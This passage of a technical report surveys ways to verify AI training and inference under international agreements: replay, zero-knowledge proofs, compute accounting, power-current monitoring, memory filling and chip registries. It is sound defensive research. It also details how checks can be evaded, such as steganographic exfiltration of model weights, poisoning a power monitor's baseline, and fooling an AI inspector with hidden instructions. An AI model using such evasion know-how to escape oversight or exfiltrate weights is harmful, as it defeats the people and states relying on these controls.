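The network gateway doesn't stop a dishonest operator from hiding messages in the wording of a model's answers, a technique called steganography. A prover could use such messages to smuggle the results of secret work out of a monitored site. A spy who had broken into the prover's servers could use them to steal the model, so the prover also has a reason to want the answers checked.

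Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used the method with the shared seed to limit such messages. An attacker can hide one bit at a position where the check would accept two tokens, but nothing where it would accept only one. They added up what each position could carry to calculate the most that any attacker could send without producing a token that the check rejects. For a model with 30 billion weights, this was under 0.5% of what the attacker could send with no check.

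In their example, a service runs a one-terabyte model and sends out a terabyte of text a day. Stealing the model would take about one day without the check and more than 200 days with it. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker who also controls the questions can halve this slowdown to about 100 times. The calculation also assumes that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy, that the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check, and that the model can't leave the building any other way.

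The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's summary gives a rate under 1 in 100, but its list of results gives 1 in 10,000. Both rates apply to single tokens. At 1 in 10,000, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token, and at 1 in 100 nearly all would. A verifier would therefore have to combine the tokens' scores before accusing anyone. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to the operator, because the best choice depends on how the attacker spreads the message.

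A 200-fold slowdown also protects a large fleet much less than a small service. A token chosen freely from 200,000 possibilities can carry up to 17.6 bits, and 0.5% of that is a little under 0.1 bits. If each token carries 0.1 bits and each of the 200,000 chips in the earlier fleet produces 2,000 tokens a second, the fleet's tokens carry a total of 40 million bits a second.

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

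That is five megabytes a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days and the two-terabyte model in the earlier example in 4.6 days. Cankaya roughly estimated that everything else that might leak through the gateway would total 100 bits a second. Extra checks would not help, because a message that stays within the tolerance passes them all.

### Replaying an answer exactly

Cankaya's method removes the need for a tolerance. He found that a verifier can reproduce a model's calculations to the last bit if the prover records five things and the software avoids routines that run operations in a random order.

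| What the prover records | Why the result depends on it |
|---|---|
| The type of chip | Generations of chips add numbers in groups of different sizes |
| The exact weights, in the compressed form in use | Compression changes the numbers themselves |
| How the operator divided the model among chips | The chips combine partial sums in a different order |
| Software versions and any custom routines | The software decides most of the order |
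| The batch size at each forward pass | The software often picks a different routine for a different batch size |

The first four rarely change, and the batch size adds only one number per forward pass. The prover also has to record the seed and the other settings that control token choice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list that includes driver versions, the order of requests and the state of the memory that stores earlier results. It describes these records as necessary but not sufficient, because an exact match can still fail if the two environments are not equivalent.

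Cankaya ran models on several types of Nvidia chip and got identical results whenever these conditions were the same, even on different copies of the same chip. He then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier would not need the prover's type of chip. Its predictions for parts of a model with four billion weights matched four types of chip exactly, except when Nvidia's software on the H100 used an undocumented routine, as it sometimes did for short texts. In a test with 100 tokens, 38% of the predicted numbers for one stage of the calculation were wrong.

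Cankaya's program is slow, but the verifier only has to check a sample. He calculates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three powerful server processors. Checking 32,000 much longer answers a day would take up to 275. He adds that imitating the rounding would multiply both numbers by at least ten. That makes the range about 30 to 2,750 processors, so his summary of "tens to hundreds" is a little optimistic. Checking the 3,200 answers on AI chips would take the equivalent of less than three hours a day on one chip.

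Checking for an exact match would also help reveal undeclared work. If a prover declared a batch of four requests but secretly ran five, the rounding errors would usually change. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and when the chips processed long texts in a single pass, batch size stopped affecting the results above about 4,000 tokens. A verifier that replayed the work on a different type of chip without imitating the original chip's rounding could not detect the batch size.

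### What exact replay would change

With exact replay, a prover can no longer hide messages in rounding errors. It could still put false answers in the traffic and hope that the verifier doesn't pick them. Even at the maximum of 17.6 bits per token, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 1.3% of the tokens the 200,000-chip fleet generates in a day. If the verifier checked 3,000 answers that day, about 40 of them would be false. Spreading the theft over a year would not lower the total, because the verifier would keep checking 3,000 answers every day.

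But if the prover can send a short message, such as a password or a decision, in one false answer, the verifier has about one chance in 5.7 million of picking that answer to check.

A match also doesn't rule out that the prover chose the declared conditions to its own advantage. If the prover picks the seeds, it can choose ones that produce the wording it wants, so the seeds should come from a shared coin flip. The prover's control over batch sizes is harder to remove, because they depend on how many customers are waiting. An agreement could make that control matter less by requiring software whose results don't depend on batch size, but the verifier would then lose the trace that undeclared requests leave in the results.

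Exact replay would also make false alarms much rarer. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service built for repeatable inference, claims that checking an answer only requires comparing two files. A mismatch would then point to a hardware fault, an incomplete record or cheating, and the prover could not blame it on ordinary rounding.

### Is a repeatable system too expensive?

Operators choose the fastest routine for each job, and the fastest one may add numbers in a different order every time. The usual objection to replay is that a large company would have to give up some of this speed throughout its software. In a 2025 test that Cankaya cites, an early set of routines that give the same result for every batch size reduced output by about 20%. In the example fleet, that loss would equal switching off 40,000 chips.

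For inference, the objection has become much weaker. Cankaya's method leaves the software as it is and records the batch size. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V4 model on repeatable routines that don't depend on batch size. DeepSeek says these routines add minimal overhead, and it had a commercial reason to avoid slow ones. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and consider all of them fairly easy to remove. They also point to Google's AI chips, which have long produced repeatable results.

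Using whole numbers would avoid rounding, so sums would be the same in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results on a CPU and a GPU. However, it compares its program's speed only with that of a slow version of the same program, so it does not show that the approach could compete with ordinary AI software.

Training is harder to repeat exactly because common software uses routines that run operations in a random order when chips calculate weight changes and combine their results. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya says developers of frontier models already prefer them because they make training more stable and errors easier to trace. He cites DeepSeek in support, but he tested only inference himself.

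Imitating AI chips on ordinary processors would not be practical for checking a whole training run. By Cankaya's figures, replaying even 1% of the example run within 116 days would take about 74,000 processors. The verifier would need real AI chips, probably of the same type as the prover's, and would have to guard against chips rigged to confirm false results. Replaying a single disputed step would take 1,000 ordinary processors about nine days, once somebody had extended the imitation program to cover training.

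## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

For a replay, the prover has to bring its weights and its customers' text into a room with the verifier's computers. With a zero-knowledge proof, both could stay on the prover's own machines. The prover would repeat the computation there and hand over a file showing that the result is correct, which the verifier could check without seeing the weights or text. The warhead test with preloaded bubble detectors is a physical version of the same idea.

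### The statement to prove

The prover has to convince the verifier of a statement of the form "I know a secret w such that C(x, w) = y". C is a computation that both sides know, x is its public input and y is its public result. If C runs a model's forward pass, w could be the weights, x a question and y the answer. C also has to hash the weights, and y has to include the hash the prover committed to earlier. Otherwise the prover could invent weights that give any answer it liked.

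A zero-knowledge proof has three properties. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Most proof systems for AI are meant for customers, who know the question they asked and the answer they received. In an agreement, a rival state must not see either, so both would be part of the secret w. Only hashes would be public: the commitment to the weights and the hash that a network tap recorded.

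### Checking a product without multiplying

A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To get one entry of the product, a computer multiplies each number in a row of the first table by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds the results. In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product that takes much less work than calculating it.

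Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last entry is 51. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and treats them as the vector (2, 3). Multiplying B by this vector gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by (2, 3) gives (104, 239), so the claim is false. If the verifier picks each number at random from a million possibilities, a false product passes at most one time in a million.

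The savings grow with the size of the matrices. For two square matrices of width 5,120, which is typical for a model with 32 billion weights, the full product takes 134 billion multiplications. The check takes about 79 million, or 1,700 times fewer.

Freivalds' check keeps nothing secret, because the verifier needs to hold both matrices. Modern systems apply random tests to data that the prover has committed to but not revealed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models that relies on one such test, called sumcheck. Suppose the prover has committed to four numbers arranged in a square, with 2 and 7 in the top row and 3 and 5 in the bottom row, and claims that they add up to 17.

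1. The prover adds up the columns, which gives 5 on the left and 12 on the right. It sends the line 5 + 7X, which equals 5 when X is 0 and 12 when X is 1.
2. The verifier checks that 5 + 12 = 17. It then picks a random value for X, say 10, where the line gives 75.
3. The prover extends each row along a line in the same way. At X = 10, the bottom row gives 3 + 2 × 10 = 23 and the top row gives 2 + 5 × 10 = 52. The claim is now that these two numbers add up to 75.

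The first round reduces a claim about four numbers to a claim about two. A second round reduces it to a claim about one number, which the verifier checks against the commitment. A prover that falsely claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different line, such as 5 + 8X, which gives 85 at X = 10. Its claim about the rows would then be false too. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false claim leads to a true one in the next round only if the verifier picks the crossing point. Solberg's system picks from about 2¹²⁴ possible points.

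An entry in a matrix product is also a sum, so the same method works, with curves in place of lines. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. In practice, the prover calculates the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, because it can't control the hash's output. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later. The column totals in the example reveal something about the secret numbers, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with random values.

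Other steps are harder to prove. Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, and provers usually handle it by showing that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured proof times for four models with one to two billion weights, on texts of 512 tokens. The whole proof took 41 to 59 seconds, and softmax accounted for 56–64% of that time. Most of the matrix products together took four to six seconds.

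### What both sides still have to trust

Soundness depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve. zkLLM, a system from 2024, relies on elliptic curves, and someone with a large enough quantum computer could solve the underlying problem and forge proofs. Sable relies on hash functions, as does FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic published in November 2026. Nobody knows a quantum method that would break good hash functions outright, so these two systems should remain sound, which would be an advantage in an agreement meant to last for decades.

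Some systems also need a setup ceremony, in which the participants create public parameters from a secret random number and then destroy it. Anyone who kept the number could forge proofs. Each participant usually contributes a share, and a forger would need all the shares, so two rival states could each contribute one, and each would need to trust only itself. They could also avoid the ceremony by using a hash-based system, which generally doesn't need one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents another system without a ceremony and applies it to a DeepSeek model.

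The verifier relies on its checking program, which it can write itself. It doesn't have to trust the program that generates the proofs, because a false proof should fail the check. The prover has to trust the generating program, since an error in it could put secrets into the proof file.

Mistakes in the mathematics can also let false proofs through. Sable's arithmetic wraps round at about 2.1 billion, as the hours on a clock do at 12. A wrong sum would pass if it differed from the right one by exactly that amount, so Solberg had to prove a limit on every intermediate value.

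FlashProve comes with two checking programs, a fast one and a slow one written in the proof system Lean. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a machine-checked proof shows that the slow one accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two programs agreed on every test. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match, and nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also warned that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. States could probably prevent this leak by releasing proofs on a fixed schedule.

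### How fast provers have become

Early systems were slow. ZKML, one of the first to handle language models, took about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. zkLLM made proofs practical for a model with 13 billion weights, and systems from 2026 go well beyond that.

| System | Weights in the model | Text covered | Hardware | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
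| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | One Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | One Nvidia H100 | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | No |

Per weight used and per token, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM, and Sable is about 44 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from newer chips. zkLLM and FlashProve must also commit to each model once, which takes 16 minutes for zkLLM and 39 minutes for FlashProve.

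Proofs still take far more computation than running the model. In Anthropic's tests, FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software on the same texts. Solberg puts Sable's overhead at about 90 times relative to SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and its cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model, compared with FlashProve's 110, but has not published its code. Attestable labels its figures alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

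Some older estimates make proofs look much slower than they are. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. The estimate multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, as if each token took 803 seconds, but that time already covers 2,048 tokens. A prover that knows the whole answer can run it through the model in one pass and prove that pass.

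Sable's lack of secrecy would matter in an agreement because each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the whole model. At the 3,000 checks a day in the earlier example, the verifier would have it within a week. Adding secrecy may take little extra computation. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a tool called VEIL adds zero knowledge to hash-based systems of this kind for about 3% more work, although its mathematics has not been peer reviewed.

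FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment covers only about 16 million requests. At 3,000 checks a day, a commitment would last more than 14 years. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design that applies a new mask to the weights in every proof, which removes this limit.

### What 10,800 valid proofs would show

Suppose the prover assigns 100 A100s to proving randomly selected records. At zkLLM's speed, each chip completes 86,400 / 803 = 107.6 proofs a day, so the group completes about 10,800. If all of them are valid, the verifier can work out how many false records could still have escaped. With a share p of false records, the chance that every proof succeeds is

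(1 − p)¹⁰⁸⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is 0.028%. The verifier can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of the records are false, equivalent to 56 chips in the fleet of 200,000. If the prover could not prove one of the records, the limit would rise to about 0.044%.

With FlashProve on 100 H100s, the prover could cover about 930,000 requests a day, and the limit would fall to 0.0003%, or less than one chip. However, FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one token of each answer, so a prover could have altered the rest. A setting that checks every token ran at about the same speed but applies a looser test.

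The calculation is valid only if each record represents the same amount of work and the model is no larger than the one measured. The prover must also have committed to the records before anyone drew the sample. Above all, the records must cover all the work. If 2,000 of the 200,000 chips did work that the prover never recorded, all 10,800 proofs would still succeed, and the verifier would calculate a limit of 0.028% even though 1% of the chips were breaking the rules.

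Proofs would reduce false alarms. If a chip makes an error while generating a proof, the prover can generate it again. But if the error occurred in the original answer, the record is wrong and no valid proof exists. Sable can also fail on honest records, because some inputs push a number outside its permitted range and the program has to stop. Anyone can confirm that this happened if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the verifier could not tell it from a refusal to provide a proof.

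### Why training is harder

A proof of a training step has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass that calculates how to change each weight, and the updates to the weights. The training run in the earlier example has 100,000 steps, and each depends on the one before.

The best-known early system, Kaizen, combines the proofs of successive training steps. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, cut the time per step to tens of seconds for networks of that size. Although *zkLLMPoT* has "proof of training" in its title, the times it gives, at most 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion weights, are for proving a forward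 pass. Such a proof can't show how many operations the training took.

Other projects prove fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step with a 13-billion-weight model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step in its fastest setting. It combines the proofs of 10,000 steps into a 2.6-megabyte file that a laptop can check in 132 milliseconds, but generating those proofs one after another would take almost two days.

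Proving an entire frontier training run is infeasible. Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times. Even if training proofs became as efficient as FlashProve's, which have roughly a hundredfold overhead, proving 1% of the run would take about as much computing as the whole run, while replaying 1% would take only 1% as much.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving only randomly chosen pieces of a step to avoid this overhead.

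1. Before training, the prover commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the model.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. Network taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. When the verifier challenges a step, the prover loads the stored weights and repeats the step on its own chips.
4. A proof program confirms that the repeated values match the earlier hashes. It then recalculates random entries, imitating the chips' rounding, and proves that they are correct.

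The paper estimates that the changes to training would add about 2–10% to its cost, mainly because the software must give repeatable results. Generating the proofs would cost extra. Storing the weights of a 405-billion-weight model from each of 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. The paper expects a working demonstration to take about three years, but nobody has built the system, and 13 open problems are listed. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or models that use only part of their weights for each token, so it would miss much of current frontier training. The claim in the title that this is "possible" is based on an argument about the design, not on measurements of the complete system.

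### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that committed data and a declared computation are consistent, but not that the data are the ones the prover really used. A prover could train a forbidden model on 30,000 chips and use a few others for a small, legal run with consistent records. Every proof about the small run would be valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore treat network taps as an independent source of evidence, although these capture only traffic between servers.

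Finished models raise the same problem. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a customer must get the model's commitment from a trusted source, not just from the company under scrutiny. Anyone can recompute a public model's commitment from its published weights. Nobody outside the prover's country could vouch for a secret military model, so the verifier would have to link that model's commitment to earlier training records and safety tests.

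What a proof guarantees also depends on the exact statement it proves. With FlashProve, an answer that the operator cut short still passes as a complete shorter answer. Sable's statement includes the rule for when an answer ends, but its verifier must see any hidden instructions that the operator placed before the question. In an agreement, a tap's hash could establish what data entered and left the building. Proving that hash would take little computing time, since Solberg's circuit for the hash function BLAKE3 takes under three microseconds per 64 bytes when it processes large batches.

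A valid proof also doesn't show that the work was allowed, but further proofs could address that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later request the result of a function computed on them. Under an agreement, that function could be an AI inspector that judges a secret conversation. The verifier would receive the verdict and a proof that the inspector produced it, without seeing the conversation, but instructions hidden in the conversation could still fool the inspector.

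A more immediate difficulty is that FlashProve and Sable both replace the original model with a version that uses integers, while AI chips normally use floating point. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 answers generated in the ordinary way with the integer model's preferred tokens. According to Ticong, none matched at every position. In one of Anthropic's test sets, the two versions disagreed on 6.8% of tokens. At that rate, about 3% of 50-token answers would match throughout if disagreements were independent.

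An operator could serve the integer model to its customers, with some loss of quality. Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0% against 88.6%. Many companies might accept that loss under a treaty. Tolerating small deviations instead would again leave room for hidden messages. If it worked, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would avoid both problems by proving the chips' actual floating-point results.

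### Proofs or replay

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists proof-based verification, oversight and infrastructure as three complementary approaches. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes replay in a sealed room its plan A and zero-knowledge proofs its plan B, if they mature.

| | Replay in a sealed room | Zero-knowledge proof |
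|---|---|---|
| Who handles the prover's plaintext | Computers of the prover, the verifier and a third party | Only the prover's own computers |
| Computing needed to check an answer | No more than generating it | About 70 to 95 times as much as ordinary processing, for FlashProve |
| Maturity for inference | Exact matches on several types of Nvidia chip | Prototypes for integer models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens in FlashProve |
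| Maturity for training | Feasible with repeatable software, but untested at frontier scale | Single steps of small networks, and fine-tuning |

The compute required is no longer a good reason to reject proofs for sampled inference. FlashProve could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in under eight hours on one H100. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights used per token, two H100s would be enough for a model that used 100 billion. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting, describes even real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

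The remaining work is mostly on what the proofs cover. A treaty would need proofs that handle much longer texts, hide the questions and answers as well as the weights, and connect to hashes from the taps. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, which a company might consider a trade secret. Until someone solves these problems, replay is the better choice for inference, and there is no serious alternative to it for training.

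Some proofs need less computation but give up some secrecy and certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a 7-billion-weight model's calculations in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove them. The verifier sees some of the model's internal values, and the guarantee depends on observed differences between models instead of a cryptographic assumption. This trade-off might suit a company and its customer better than two hostile states.

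Proofs could also help when an accusation becomes public. To accept the result of a replay, a third state has to trust the computers in the sealed room or see the confidential records itself. Any state could check a zero-knowledge proof on its own computers, so an innocent prover could clear itself without revealing the disputed record. A prover that had promised to supply such proofs could no longer cite trade secrets to refuse.

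## Computing that is never declared

Replays and zero-knowledge proofs can only check work that the prover has recorded. Suppose a prover with 200,000 chips reports honestly on 170,000 of them and says the other 30,000 are idle. It could train the forbidden model from the earlier example on those 30,000 in 116 days, and the declared work would still pass every check.

The prover can hide undeclared work on spare chips at a monitored data centre or at a site the verifier doesn't know about. At the monitored data centre, the verifier can count the chips, work out how much they could have done, and subtract the declared work. It can't do this for a hidden site until it finds the chips.

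### Making the totals add up

The subtraction is known as compute accounting. Baker and colleagues give a formula for the chip time that declared work explains:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

Efficiency here is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into useful work. Replay can confirm the declared operations, and electricity meters can show how many hours the chips were active. Efficiency is much harder to establish, because it ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

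Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The prover claims an efficiency of 40%, which gives the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used in earlier examples, but achieves 50%. Work that should take 100 hours then takes 80, which leaves 20% of the chip time free. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, that free time is equivalent to 40,000 chips. At 50% efficiency, these could perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit of 10²⁶ in 58 days.

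An understatement of ten percentage points frees even more chip time if the declared work is inefficient. Generating text is often inefficient because the chips spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. The table assumes that the hidden training runs at 50% efficiency.

| Efficiency claimed | Real efficiency | Chip time freed | Time for the freed chips to reach 10²⁶ operations |
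|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 11% | 104 days |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 58 days |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 23 days |

The verifier can protect itself by assuming a high efficiency, but this penalises honest provers who are less efficient. If it assumes 50% and an honest prover manages only 40%, a fifth of the prover's chip time will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the prover reach the assumed figure. That would mean giving technology to a rival, but not much, since developers commonly reach about 50% in training already.

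A verifier can also estimate how much computing a chip has done by multiplying the energy it uses by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. But that number depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results, so a prover could claim that this repetition explains its extra power use. Even honest operation varies, as Meta found when the speed of its Llama 3 training changed by 1–2% with the time of day, which is equivalent to 2,000 to 4,000 chips in the example fleet.

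A few ordinary meters can measure a whole building's power use. Smaller margins of error might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### Recognising work by its electric current

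A sensor can also record how a chip's current rises and falls, which differs between training and inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 1,610 recordings from a probe on one chip's power supply, including 680 of deliberately disguised work. A program that learned from labelled examples was 97% accurate on unfamiliar types of model. One disguise mixes small weight updates into inference. The program caught only 48–88% of these cases, but a further test raised the figure to at least 98%.

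Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach. He trained a program only on the declared work of one Nvidia H200, and it raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time.

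The prover could corrupt this monitor at the start by secretly training while the verifier records the supposedly permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It raised no extra false alarms that might have revealed the problem, and it still flagged undisguised training. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

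At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a fleet of 200,000 chips would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could respond only when thousands of chips set off alarms together, as they probably would during a large hidden run. But the experiment used a model with just 168 million weights, and nobody adapted the disguises to defeat the detector. Sensors also work better alongside replay. Kimpson cites related work in which power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden computing once the verifier could re-run the declared work.

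### Filling the memory

A hidden model needs somewhere to stay. The verifier can take up that space by filling a machine's memory with random data.

1. The verifier sends the data, or a short seed from which the machine calculates them.
2. The machine writes the data to every free location.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of locations picked at random and times each reply.

Suppose a rack of machines can store 500 terabytes in its memory and on its disks. If the prover uses some of that space to keep the two-terabyte model from the earlier example, 0.4% of the random data must be missing. With about 750 requests, the verifier would have a 95% chance of asking for a missing piece.

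The time limit is meant to stop the prover from fetching that piece from elsewhere. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists the relevant delays.

| Where the data are | Time to read them |
|---|---|
| The machine's own memory | 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds |
| Another machine's memory, over a fast network | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state disk | About 3 microseconds |

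On a carefully tuned connection, random variation should be about ten times smaller than the delay of a network fetch, but Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a network probe could distinguish one server's memory from another's. The alternative is to unplug the cables between the machines during the test.

The prover must also be unable to discard data and recalculate it on request. In samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, which reports tests by Amodo Design, each stored value depends on a long series of earlier hashes. Recovering a discarded value took at least 65,536 hashes, but the test processor could calculate only 40,900 within the one-millisecond time limit. A machine could fetch data from a neighbouring machine hundreds of times in a millisecond, so the verifier would have to fill the memory of all connected machines at once to stop the prover from moving its model between them.

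Amodo has demonstrated the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, filling more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk. samdorey estimates that the method would take 43 minutes on one tray of Nvidia's much larger GB200 system if the disks were left out, based on speeds measured on a server with H200 chips. Including the disks could raise that to more than 24 hours, because disks slow down as they fill. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. Repeating the procedure every month would take up 0.1% of the machine's working time without disks and 3.3% with them.

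Some space always remains, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to run the test, and network switches have their own memory. A successful test shows only that the model was absent at that moment. To use it again, the prover would have to bring it back in, and the network taps might detect the transfer.

To leave no room for undeclared computing between tests, the verifier would have to keep all spare memory filled while the declared work runs. A theoretical research note, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, points out that the prover could get around this by moving data to a disk or calculations to an ordinary processor. Its method for checking arbitrary work relies on cryptography that is far too slow to use, and the author warns that the note probably contains major errors. Chips declared idle are easier to check because the verifier can keep them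 busy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes timed matrix multiplications, which the verifier can check with little compute and which would be hard for the prover to pass to another machine.

### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

Chips that are training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a chatbot mostly send out text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose letting chips communicate freely within a group of, say, 128, but giving the group only a slow link to everything else. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the prover's code.

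In the example run, 30,000 chips would form about 234 groups of 128. Each training step takes 100 seconds, and then the groups must exchange two terabytes of weight changes. By Cankaya's traffic estimates, 128 chips serving a chatbot send out less than half a gigabit a second. If each group were limited to that rate, each exchange would take about nine hours, and the run would last around 100 years instead of 116 days.

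But some training methods let each group work alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. If they combined only every 500 steps, each nine-hour exchange would follow almost 14 hours of computing. The chips could start on the next 500 steps during the exchange, so the limit might not slow the run at all. This assumes that the model still learns well with such rare exchanges, and that each group has enough memory to train the whole model.

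A tighter limit would be more effective. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, a group needs only one megabyte a second for its text. At that limit, an exchange would take 23 days, and the 200 exchanges in the run would take almost 13 years. Compressing each change from 16 bits to 4 would reduce this to just over three years, and less frequent exchanges would reduce it further. The tighter limit would also hinder legitimate work with images and video.

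Scher and Thiergart consider progress in distributed training one of the main difficulties for verification. It could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together, so they think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

### Tracking chips to find hidden sites

None of these checks helps with a building that no inspector has visited. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared hardware from their network monitoring. When a reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that secret data centres would defeat the system, Cankaya agreed and said the solutions were more political than technical.

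Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for buildings, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. In a chip registry, each chip would have an identity that is hard to copy, and its owner would report its location from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a state has registered two million chips and moved 20,000 of them to a secret site. Those 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 145 days. If inspectors asked to see 300 randomly chosen registered chips, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the state couldn't produce. MIRI's *Summary* says that inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately with current technology, if governments let them in.

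Sampling can't reveal a chip that was never in the registry. Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million for 2024. The parties would have to trace the owners of all these chips after the fact. Smuggled chips and chips from a secret factory would also be missing from the registry.

The verifier could look for undeclared hardware by comparing the registry with factory output, customs data and payments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests watching for imports that exceed the needs of a country's declared data centres, and requiring banks to report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. A state could try to evade these checks by making its own chips, using older ones or buying through shell companies. Customs data would be most useful for checking a country that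 has to import its chips.

### Power lines and satellite images

A hidden data centre still has to bring in electricity and get rid of heat. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Chips at the site | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 36 megawatts | 96 days |
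| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | 9.5 months |
| 5,000 | 6 megawatts | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | Nearly 8 years |

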